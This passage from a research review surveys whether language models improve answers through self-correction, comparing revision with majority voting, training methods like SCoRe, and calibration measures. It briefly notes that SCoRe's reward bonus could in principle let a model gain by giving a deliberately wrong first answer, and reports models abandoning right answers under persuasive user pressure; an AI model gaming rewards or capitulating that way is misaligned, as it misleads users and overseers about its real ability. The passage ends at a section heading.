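All five gains are statistically significant. Mistral changed more right answers to wrong ones than any other model, but only about five. This is the clearest evidence so far that self-correction can work, though it comes from a task with an unusually simple check.

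### Less checkable tasks

The results were more mixed on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning problem. On questions with open answers, all five models improved, by between 1.4 points (Gemini 3 Pro) and 11.7 points (DeepSeek). On multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek gained 3.8 points and Gemini Flash Lite 5.8, but the other three models changed little. Mistral fell from 27.8% to 26.5% and Claude from 35.0% to 34.5%. Claude's gains and losses nearly offset each other. Out of 400 answers, it changed 51 from wrong to right and 53 (13.25%) from right to wrong, the highest rate of right-to-wrong changes in the study.

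Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, shows why a rise in accuracy needs a closer look. Claude went from 22 right answers to 27 on 200 multiple-choice questions, yet it kept only 5 of the original 22. DeepSeek went from 27 to 40 and kept 10. With this much turnover, many of the right answers were probably guesses both times. Stav and colleagues mark DeepSeek's gain as significant, but its 30 fixes and 17 losses give a McNemar statistic of 3.6, just short of the usual threshold of 3.84. (A one-sided test, which looks only for gains, would pass it.)

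The study also included word games, where there may be no single right move. Gemini Flash Lite's score in Wordle, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude replaced 98.7% of its clues when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Smaller differences in these games mean little, since Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its reported revision rate was 0.0%.

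To find out which tasks benefit, Stav and colleagues asked two language models to score the 23 kinds of BBEH problem on how easy they are to verify and how much reasoning they need. They compared these scores with the average gain across the five models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for the amount of reasoning needed. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gains (0.05), so it is unlikely to explain them.

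| Kind of problem | Verifiability score | Reasoning score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 points |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 points |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 points |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 points |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 points |

Neither score predicts the gain on a particular task very well. Bracket matching problems were the most verifiable but gained only 3.1 points, and the zebra puzzles gained the most despite a below-average verifiability score. The correlations are based on 23 kinds of problem and scores from language models, so they don't establish that verifiability causes the gains. They are a good reason to test it directly, for example by making the same problem easier or harder to check.

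### The comparison at equal computation

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same amount of computation, such as voting over several answers. They ran every model at temperature 0, so they also had no second independent answer to compare with the revised one. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a model can improve its first answer, but not about whether revision is worth the extra computation.

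If Mistral had made two independent attempts at each SAT formula, each right 34.6% of the time, and a perfect checker had picked a working solution whenever there was one, it would have solved at most 1 − 0.654² = 57% of the formulas, and fewer if some were harder than others. Revision solved 65.0%, so a second attempt of the same quality as the first can't explain Mistral's result, even with perfect selection. For the three models in the middle, revision came within three points of the corresponding limit.

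The revision prompt sets out a procedure for checking every clause, while the first prompt just asks the model to analyse the formula and give a solution. A first prompt with the same procedure might capture much of the gain in one response. Kamoi and colleagues call for the best possible first answer, and meeting that standard would require testing such a prompt.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) used mathematics questions to run the comparison that Stav and colleagues left out. Three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, answered 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including its critiques, and compared the method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. Self-Refine, a 2023 procedure in which a model drafts an answer, critiques it and rewrites it, ran for three rounds.

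| | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six cases, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single answer but generated about five or six times as many tokens. Voting was more accurate than Self-Refine in all six, and three of the differences (the 3B model on GSM8K and the 7B model on both benchmarks) remained significant after Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods. Across 36 comparisons involving seven methods, no method reliably beat voting, and voting was reliably better in ten.

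Mirzaei's results also suggest that the models' judgement is part of the problem. The Reflexion method retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all 300 of its answers correct, although about a quarter of them were wrong on GSM8K and more than half on MATH-500. In another test, Mirzaei drew eight answers and either asked the model to pick the best or chose the most common one. Choosing the most common answer was more accurate by 17.3 points for the 3B model on MATH-500, but by only 1.3 points for the 7B model, a difference that chance could explain. Larger models may be better judges, so these results may not apply to current frontier systems.

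*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), however, cites work by Sharma and Chopra (2025) in which the model produced answers in sequence, and a vote that took its uncertainty into account beat ordinary voting at equal computation. Voting also requires final answers that can be counted, which essays don't have.

### Training models to revise

If prompting is not enough, a developer can train a model to revise. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, called SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first showed that the obvious approach, training on examples of successful corrections, works poorly. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it was asked to revise. After training on pairs of wrong and right solutions, revision raised its accuracy by 1.8 points,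 mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons why training a model on examples of corrections can fail to teach it to correct itself. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. The training can also teach the model to give the best first answer it can and then leave it unchanged, which scores just as well on the training problems as learning to correct.

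Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers, solves the first problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. It doesn't solve the second. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for right second answers, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

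bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it spoils a right one, and 0 otherwise. If α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a larger total reward (1 + α) than two right answers (2). A model could in principle increase its reward by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. There is no sign that the model did this, since its first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

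After training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Training increased corrections more on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the model was Gemini 1.0 Pro. The share that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and after training, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

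With SCoRe, revision followed by voting also beat voting alone when both used 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions gained 7.4 points, while drawing 16, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5. The comparison matches the number of solutions, not tokens, but it is still better evidence for revision at equal compute than anything in Mirzaei's results for untrained models.

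S²R, a 2025 method that *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* lists alongside SCoRe, trains a model to check and correct its answers, using signals about the process as well as the final result. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and train two tiny networks to work alongside it. One estimates whether a solution is wrong, and the other picks where to cut it off and insert a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." This is aided correction because the networks learned from answers marked right or wrong.

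On six mathematics benchmarks, with four models trained to reason at length, Jeon and colleagues report an average accuracy of 55.3% across 16 solutions with corrections, against 37.1% across 32 independent solutions. But drawing more solutions doesn't raise their average accuracy. It is fairer to compare accuracy when the first network chooses one solution per question, which is 63.0% with correction and 52.0% without. Tight length limits also cut off many solutions before they reached an answer, and an instruction to be concise helps with that whether or not the reasoning contained a mistake. When the limit was doubled, the method's lead in average accuracy over the next-best method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9. SCoRe scored 52.3% at the doubled limit, below simpler methods such as Reflexion, which scored 55.3%.

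### Models that already check their work

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, often check that working without being asked, so a separate revision may add little. Consistent with this, the Gemini Pro models in the study by Stav and colleagues gained only 1 to 3 points on SAT, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. On SAT there was almost nothing left to fix, but on Humanity's Last Exam Gemini 2.5 Pro had ample room to improve and rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, correcting 17 wrong answers and changing 15 right answers to wrong ones.

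*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also finds only marginal gains from adding self-correction to DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model, and suggests that the model's built-in checking already does what the added step would do. *First Try Matters* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation. It compares the first candidate answer in a reasoning model's response with the final answer, and finds that the first largely determines accuracy. The models also reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

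Self-correction doesn't always improve accuracy on tasks with easily checked answers, either. In *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), GPT-4o used Self-Refine on the Game of 24, one of the tasks that Kamoi and colleagues expected to suit self-correction. Its accuracy fell by 4.1 points, with 10.2% of puzzles going from wrong to right and 14.3% from right to wrong. The reasoning model o3-mini gained 3.1 points, with 8.2% going from wrong to right and 5.1% from right to wrong. Only a few puzzles changed in each direction, so the difference between the models is suggestive at best.

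*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of reasoning models. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and graded the answers against checklists of about ten items each. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and reached 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the next prompt listed the checklist items an answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose by 79.7 points to 98.4%. So the models could make the changes once they knew what was missing. However, the checklist partly reveals what a good answer contains, so failure to notice mistakes accounts for only part of the gap between the results with and without feedback. In a separate test on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with short numerical answers, Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers without feedback.

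Voting has its own limits with reasoning models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition problems and took a majority vote over 16 answers. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time. They then drew eight fresh answers from the same model and replaced the voted answer if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. This raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When they instead had the model write eight programs to compute the answer and ran them, the same rule raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Requiring six programs to agree raised it by 2.6 points without replacing any right answers.

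These were new attempts, so they don't measure what revision would have added. Ma and Zhang also used one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, to compare outside evidence with the model's own judgement. Running its programs changed 15 votes on five questions and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. When the model instead predicted what the same programs would output, no votes changed.

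## Does self-correction make a model's confidence better calibrated?

Even if self-correction changed none of a model's answers, it could help users decide which ones to check by making the model more confident in its right answers and less confident in its wrong ones. Two studies that tracked calibration over repeated rounds of self-correction reached opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues found that calibration error fell and then settled when a model revised its answers to questions about social bias. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), found that calibration error rose when two models revised their answers to exam questions (this is a different group from Huang and colleagues, 2023). To see why the results differ, we need to know what each study counted as confidence.

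### Where a confidence number comes from

On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually read the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to 1. If a model gives 0.45 to (a), 0.30 to (b), 0.15 to (c) and the remaining 0.10 to tokens that aren't options, its confidence in (a) is 0.45/0.90 = 0.50.

Free text is harder. "24 dollars" and "She spends $24" have the same meaning but different tokens, so the probability of either wording understates how sure the model is of the amount. Some researchers average over the tokens of the answer anyway, which at least stops long answers from looking doubtful just because they are long. Semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced, deals with the wording directly. The researcher samples several answers to the same prompt, groups them by meaning, and measures the spread:

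H = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of answers in group g, with answers either counted equally or weighted by their probability. If seven of ten sampled answers mean 24 dollars, two mean 18 and one means 12, the entropy is 0.80. Low entropy shows only that the model is consistent. If all ten answers mean the same amount, the entropy is zero even if that amount is wrong.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence in one answer from uncertainty, which is the spread of probability over all possible answers. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.5, its confidence in that answer is the same whether the remaining probability goes to one other answer or is split evenly among five. But the entropy, which measures uncertainty, is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second.

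Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In a related method, P(True), they show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

Revision makes token probabilities harder to interpret as a measure of confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to use these probabilities in their main analysis but ran into a problem with models that reason before answering. Once the model has settled on C in its reasoning, it is very likely to write C next, whether or not C is right. In a self-correction dialogue, the input already includes the model's earlier answer, so a rise in token probabilities over the rounds may partly reflect the model's tendency to repeat itself.

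Stated confidence avoids this problem, but asking for it can affect the next revision. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) prevent this by asking on a separate branch of the conversation, which the model doesn't see when it revises.

### Measuring calibration

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

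ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each confidence value:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and 80% confident in every answer. The table shows two things that revision might do.

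| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Revision raises only confidence | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Revision raises accuracy more than confidence | 80% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Confidence rises in both cases, but the gap between confidence and accuracy widens from 20 points to 30 in one and narrows to 5 in the other. We therefore need to know how accuracy changed to tell whether a rise in confidence made calibration better or worse.

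A low ECE isn't enough to make confidence useful, either. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Suppose a second model is also right on 60 of 100 questions. It reports 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% in the other 40, of which 6 are right. Its ECE is also zero. The Brier score distinguishes the two models, at 0.24 for the first and 0.11 for the second.

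AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second scores 0.88.

If a model is consistently overconfident, temperature scaling can correct this with little compute. The developer divides the logits by a number T before applying the softmax and picks the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers. Logits of 3, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. The options stay in the same order, so the model's top answer doesn't change. Because the same T applies to every question, temperature scaling also does little to help separate right answers from wrong ones.

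Semantic entropy doesn't run from 0 to 1, so we can't subtract it from accuracy. For free text, Liu and colleagues use rank-calibration error, which compares how outputs rank on uncertainty and on quality. If an output is less uncertain than 80% of the others, the average quality at its level of uncertainty should also be higher than for 80% of the others. The error is the average difference between these two percentiles. It is zero if lower uncertainty always goes with better quality.

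ECE can change without any change in calibration if the scoring software can read an answer only before or only after revision. For example, a model might be 80% confident in each answer and right 80% of the time. If the software can't read 10% of its answers, all of them right, measured accuracy is 70% and ECE is 0.10. A revision that only fixes the format brings ECE down to zero. Chen and colleagues studied how this problem affects accuracy. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, formatting effects on accuracy were larger than the effects of changes between readable answers.

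Small samples also make calibration hard to measure. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 15 questions, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 8 points on average, by chance alone. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) asked three models to elaborate on their answers over five turns and reported significant ECE changes for two of them, but used only 15 questions per model. In a control condition, each question started a fresh conversation every time, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE still fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second repetitions. Nothing carries over between fresh conversations, so the drop must be an artefact, and the changes in the multi-turn condition could be too.

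### How well calibrated models are before revision

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked for a confidence number each time. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answers and were right 79% of the time. In some cases confidence was far above accuracy, and in others it was far below. In the table, LSAT-AR is a set of logic problems from a law school admission test, and SAT-EN is a set of reading questions from a college admission test. In HaluEval, the models state their confidence in an answer that the researchers supply.

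| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LSAT-AR | 96.5% | 98.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LSAT-AR | 33.7% | 88.8% | 0.57 |
| o3, SAT-EN | 97.7% | 75.6% | 0.22 |
| o3, HaluEval | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HaluEval | 52.1% | 95.7% | 0.45 |

OpenAI's o3 was badly underconfident on the reading questions, which it almost always got right. Llama was badly overconfident on logic problems that it mostly got wrong. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when they find it in people. Confidence changes less than accuracy does as tasks get harder, so it is too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones.

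To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues had the models guess how long a person of a given age and sex will live, and state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct answer. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92.0%.

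The five reasoning models were better calibrated on this task than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables, since a check of written reasoning found clear use of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and in none of GPT-4o's. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary instruction-tuned models on tasks that need reasoning, but finds the advantage less consistent on factual questions.

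The HaluEval results are the most relevant to self-correction because the prompt presented each answer as the model's own. A model faces much the same task in a self-correction round, where it judges an answer that it appears to have written earlier in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 95.7%, although about half of the HaluEval answers were deliberate fabrications. High confidence in this test was almost no guide to whether an answer was right.

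Michael and colleagues could compare stated confidence with token probabilities for three models. Stated confidence was slightly better calibrated in most cases, and token probabilities tended to be higher. But stated confidence is coarser, and on the lifespan task, 91.4% of the confidence levels the chat models stated were multiples of 5%.

### Bias questions and detoxification

Liu and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, over repeated rounds of self-correction on two tasks. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, about physical appearance, sexual orientation, religion and disability. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the options and measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). In the second task, detoxification, the model rewrote its continuation of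 a text to make it less toxic. For this task, they measured uncertainty with semantic entropy and calibration with rank-calibration error.

The model's uncertainty fell over the rounds of self-correction on both the bias questions and detoxification, and levelled off after about ten rounds. Calibration error settled sooner. On the bias questions, expected calibration error (ECE) dropped below its starting value and settled in the first or second round, while performance reached its best level in the first. On detoxification, rank-calibration error and toxicity scores both settled around the sixth round.

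Liu and colleagues conclude from these curves that self-correction works by reducing uncertainty. In their account, the instruction activates a moral concept in the model's hidden states, which lowers uncertainty, and the lower uncertainty stabilises the answers.

The timing only partly supports this, because performance stopped improving before uncertainty stopped falling. Liu and colleagues suggest that a moderate level of uncertainty is low enough to keep the outputs stable. That could explain why the answers stop changing, but not why they are better, since a model that produces the same toxic sentence every time has no semantic entropy.

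Lowering a model's uncertainty isn't sufficient to improve its answers. If we halve only the temperature, logits of 3, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model is much less uncertain, but its top answer is the same. On bias questions, the instruction could easily raise both accuracy and confidence without either causing the other. When the right answer is that one can't tell, as in the question about the grandfather and the grandson, an instruction to avoid stereotypes makes that option more probable.

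Later rounds also add similar answers to the input, which could lower uncertainty on their own. A useful control would repeat a neutral request, such as "Please answer again", for the same number of rounds. If uncertainty fell just as much but toxicity stayed high, the fall in uncertainty could not be what makes the text less toxic. Liu and colleagues show that changes in hidden states predict whether uncertainty rises or falls, but this is a prediction from observed data, not an intervention.

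An earlier version of the work, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), makes the stronger claim that the causality between uncertainty and calibration error is "bidirectional". The effect of uncertainty on calibration error is largely arithmetic, since ECE is calculated from confidence and accuracy, and a change in confidence will usually change it. It is hard to see how calibration error could affect uncertainty, because nobody tells the model its calibration error during these experiments.

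The general fall in uncertainty can't explain the improvement in rank-calibration error on detoxification, because this measure depends only on the order of the outputs. If every output became less uncertain by the same proportion, the order and the error would stay the same. The improvement must therefore come from a change in which outputs are more uncertain than others, or in how their quality compares.

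The 2024 version does contain one detail that matters a great deal for what follows. Zephyr was underconfident at the start.

### Exam questions

Huang, Li and colleagues tested two open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on all 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The second is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. In each round, the model wrote feedback on its previous answer and used it to revise the answer. The researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities and sorted it into ten bins.

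The reported expected calibration error (ECE) rose steadily over successive rounds of self-correction. By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first. Letting the models write out their reasoning before answering tended to lower ECE, particularly for Llama-2. Training the models on examples of corrections improved accuracy and calibration for Llama-2 but worsened both for the DeepSeek model.

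Overconfidence can grow without any rise in confidence, because it also grows when accuracy falls. Llama-2's accuracy fell over the rounds with the basic prompt, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would have widened even if confidence had stayed the same. For one of the reasoning variants, accuracy fell in the late rounds partly because the dialogue no longer fit into Llama-2's 4,096-token input limit. That would raise ECE but wouldn't show how the model judges its own answers.

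The size of the calibration errors is also a reason for caution. Huang, Li and colleagues note that Llama-2's ECE did not exceed 0.7 and that the DeepSeek model's was higher. An overconfident model's ECE can't be larger than its error rate, so an ECE of 0.7 would require accuracy of 30% or less, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Either the models were close to guessing or the software failed to recognise many of their right answers. The reported direction of change may still be correct, but I would not rely on the absolute values.

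The same study tested a form of temperature scaling as a fix, using an extra network to pick a temperature for each task. Calibrating once, after the model had finished all its rounds, gave the lowest ECE. The abstract recommends calibrating after every round, but in the results that method still had a relatively high ECE. Calibrating only before the first round worked badly, probably because a temperature that suits the first answers no longer suits the revised ones.

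### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement could arise because the same rise in confidence improves calibration when a model is underconfident and worsens it when the model is overconfident. Suppose repeated prompting raises confidence from 80% to 90% without changing accuracy. On an easy task with 95% accuracy, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows from 15 points to 5. On a hard task with 40% accuracy, it widens from 40 points to 50. Zephyr began underconfident on its bias questions, so a rise in confidence would bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. Llama-2 was already overconfident in its high-confidence answers on MMLU, so the same rise would widen the gap.

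The prompts also differed. An instruction to avoid stereotypes strongly hints at which option to choose, while feedback on an exam answer contains only what the model itself can work out. Accuracy was therefore more likely to rise as much as confidence on the bias questions.

*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested stated confidence on several kinds of task. Four models reviewed their reasoning for five rounds and revised both the answer and the confidence number. On average, ECE and AUROC got slightly better in mathematics and worse on factual questions.

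| | Task | Confidence measure | Calibration over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Bias questions | Option probabilities | ECE falls, then settles |
| Liu and colleagues | Detoxification | Semantic entropy | Rank-calibration error settles from about round 6 |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | Exam questions | Token probabilities | ECE rises |
| Zong and colleagues | Factual questions | Stated confidence | ECE rises on average |
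| Zong and colleagues | Mathematics | Stated confidence | Slight improvement on average |

The effect of repeated review on confidence varied by model. Over the five rounds, Llama became less confident on all three benchmarks that Zong and colleagues plotted, and Qwen became more confident. Confidence changed less in the two reasoning models they tested. A result from one model, such as Zephyr, may therefore not apply to another.

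When a model is already very overconfident, its ECE has little room to rise, which can hide the effect of self-critique on its confidence. On ComparisonQA, a set of factual multiple-choice questions, self-critique raised Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.195 to 0.238. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, so most of the increase presumably came from higher confidence. On MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition problems, ECE barely moved, from 0.609 to 0.610. Qwen was almost fully confident in every answer before it began to revise, and because it solved only 37.8% of these problems, its ECE could hardly have gone above 0.62.

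Measured calibration can depend more on the choice of confidence measure than on whether the model has been challenged. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used several confidence measures to compute the same models' expected calibration error (ECE) before and after a user tried to talk them out of their answers. On a set of factual questions, Gemma-2-9B's ECE rose from 22.4 to 26.2 points with average token probability, but fell slightly with stated confidence (48.1 to 47.4) and P(True) (44.4 to 43.6). The gap between token probability and the other two measures was several times larger than any change between turns.

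The same study shows how far confidence and accuracy can diverge when a user pressures a model to change its answer, though this is persuasion rather than self-correction. After one persuasive message, Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions rose from 6.4 to 26.4 points. Across three sets of questions, in an average of 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, the model had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

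### Changing only the confidence

When a model revises both its answer and its confidence, it is hard to tell which change affected the expected calibration error (ECE). *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed. A reasoning model answered a question, then a fresh copy of the model read the reasoning and gave a new confidence number for the original answer. Accuracy couldn't change, so any change in ECE came from the confidence numbers.

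A neutral request to reconsider the uncertainty slightly raised the average expected calibration error, while requests to look for flaws lowered it. The benefit was largest on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90 to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

Looking for flaws may improve calibration simply because it lowers confidence. This helps if the model starts out overconfident, but it can lower confidence too much. On the easier StrategyQA questions, the most critical prompt slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE). ECE doesn't measure whether the models lowered their confidence mainly in wrong answers or equally in all answers.

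Longer reasoning without a separate review doesn't reliably improve calibration either. Mei and colleagues looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. Going from the lowest effort to the highest raised average confidence in these wrong answers by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

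### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Overconfidence is easier to fix when it affects all answers alike. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a model went through five rounds of training on its own output. This changed the model's weights, unlike self-correction by prompting, but it illustrates this kind of overconfidence. Accuracy barely changed (57.3% to 56.7%), and neither did AUROC (0.711 to 0.704), but confidence, which was calibrated at the start, ended about 5 points above accuracy. Adjusting the temperature removed most of the resulting error. If self-correction prompts have the same effect, a developer could repair the calibration afterwards, but the revision would not have improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

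Qwen's confidence was a weak guide to whether its answers were correct, and self-critique barely changed that. Its AUROC went from 0.628 to 0.630 on ComparisonQA, from 0.612 to 0.603 on StrategyQA and from 0.571 to 0.578 on MATH-Perturb.

Training can improve how models revise their confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give their confidence as a number before they reason about a question and again after they answer it. On a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight model's average confidence rose from 0.785 to 0.835 when its answer was right and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 when it was wrong. The 30-billion-weight model's average confidence fell in both cases, from 0.936 to 0.868 for right answers and from 0.912 to 0.646 for wrong ones, which widened the gap between them from 0.024 to 0.222.

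## Why does a model keep or change its answer when asked again?

When a user asks a model to reconsider a question, the model's input contains its first answer, the wording of the request and sometimes another opinion. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied the first answer and the other opinion separately. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which answered 2,000 questions about city latitudes by choosing between two figures.

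In the first turn, Gemma chose a or b, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the logits of the two letters. In the second turn, they gave it the question again, along with either its first answer or "xx" in place of that answer. They also included made-up advice, attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it, or had "xx" in place of a choice. Gemma then gave a final answer.

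People who give an answer and rate their confidence remember doing both, but a language model has only the text in its input. The confidence numbers were never in that text, so replacing the answer with "xx" removed the only record of the first choice. This let the researchers compare the same model on the same question with and without its first answer in the input.

### The pull of a visible answer

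In this table, the confidence error is Gemma's final confidence in its first choice minus the confidence an ideal reasoner would have. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
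| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

When its first answer was hidden and it got no advice, Gemma was just answering the question again, so the 12% (inferred from the other figures in its column) is close to the rate at which its answer changes on a fresh attempt. When Gemma could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed it, even though the researchers told it that it could. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average.

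The model was not just copying the letter in front of it. Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task easy enough for it to get right every time, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong letter. The model changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so its response still depended on the question. In another test, the researchers invented cities and listed 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was in the input. The model still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%), which suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because text in the input outweighs knowledge stored in the weights.

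The gap disappeared when Gemma was told that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The change rates were then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This helps to rule out the explanation that Gemma was reasonably treating its own first answer as evidence. A first answer is real evidence, like a second opinion, if a model's two attempts tend to go wrong on different questions. But an answer from a similar model should be at least as informative, and Gemma gave it no extra weight.

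Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency and compare it to people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that assistants may mostly stand by what they have written in the conversations that models learn from. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) reports a similar bias in models that evaluate options. Its size depended heavily on the design of the prompt, and it may be weaker in larger models. Gemma also had to answer with a single letter, and a model with room to work through the problem again might find a reason to change its answer.

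### How much weight disagreement gets

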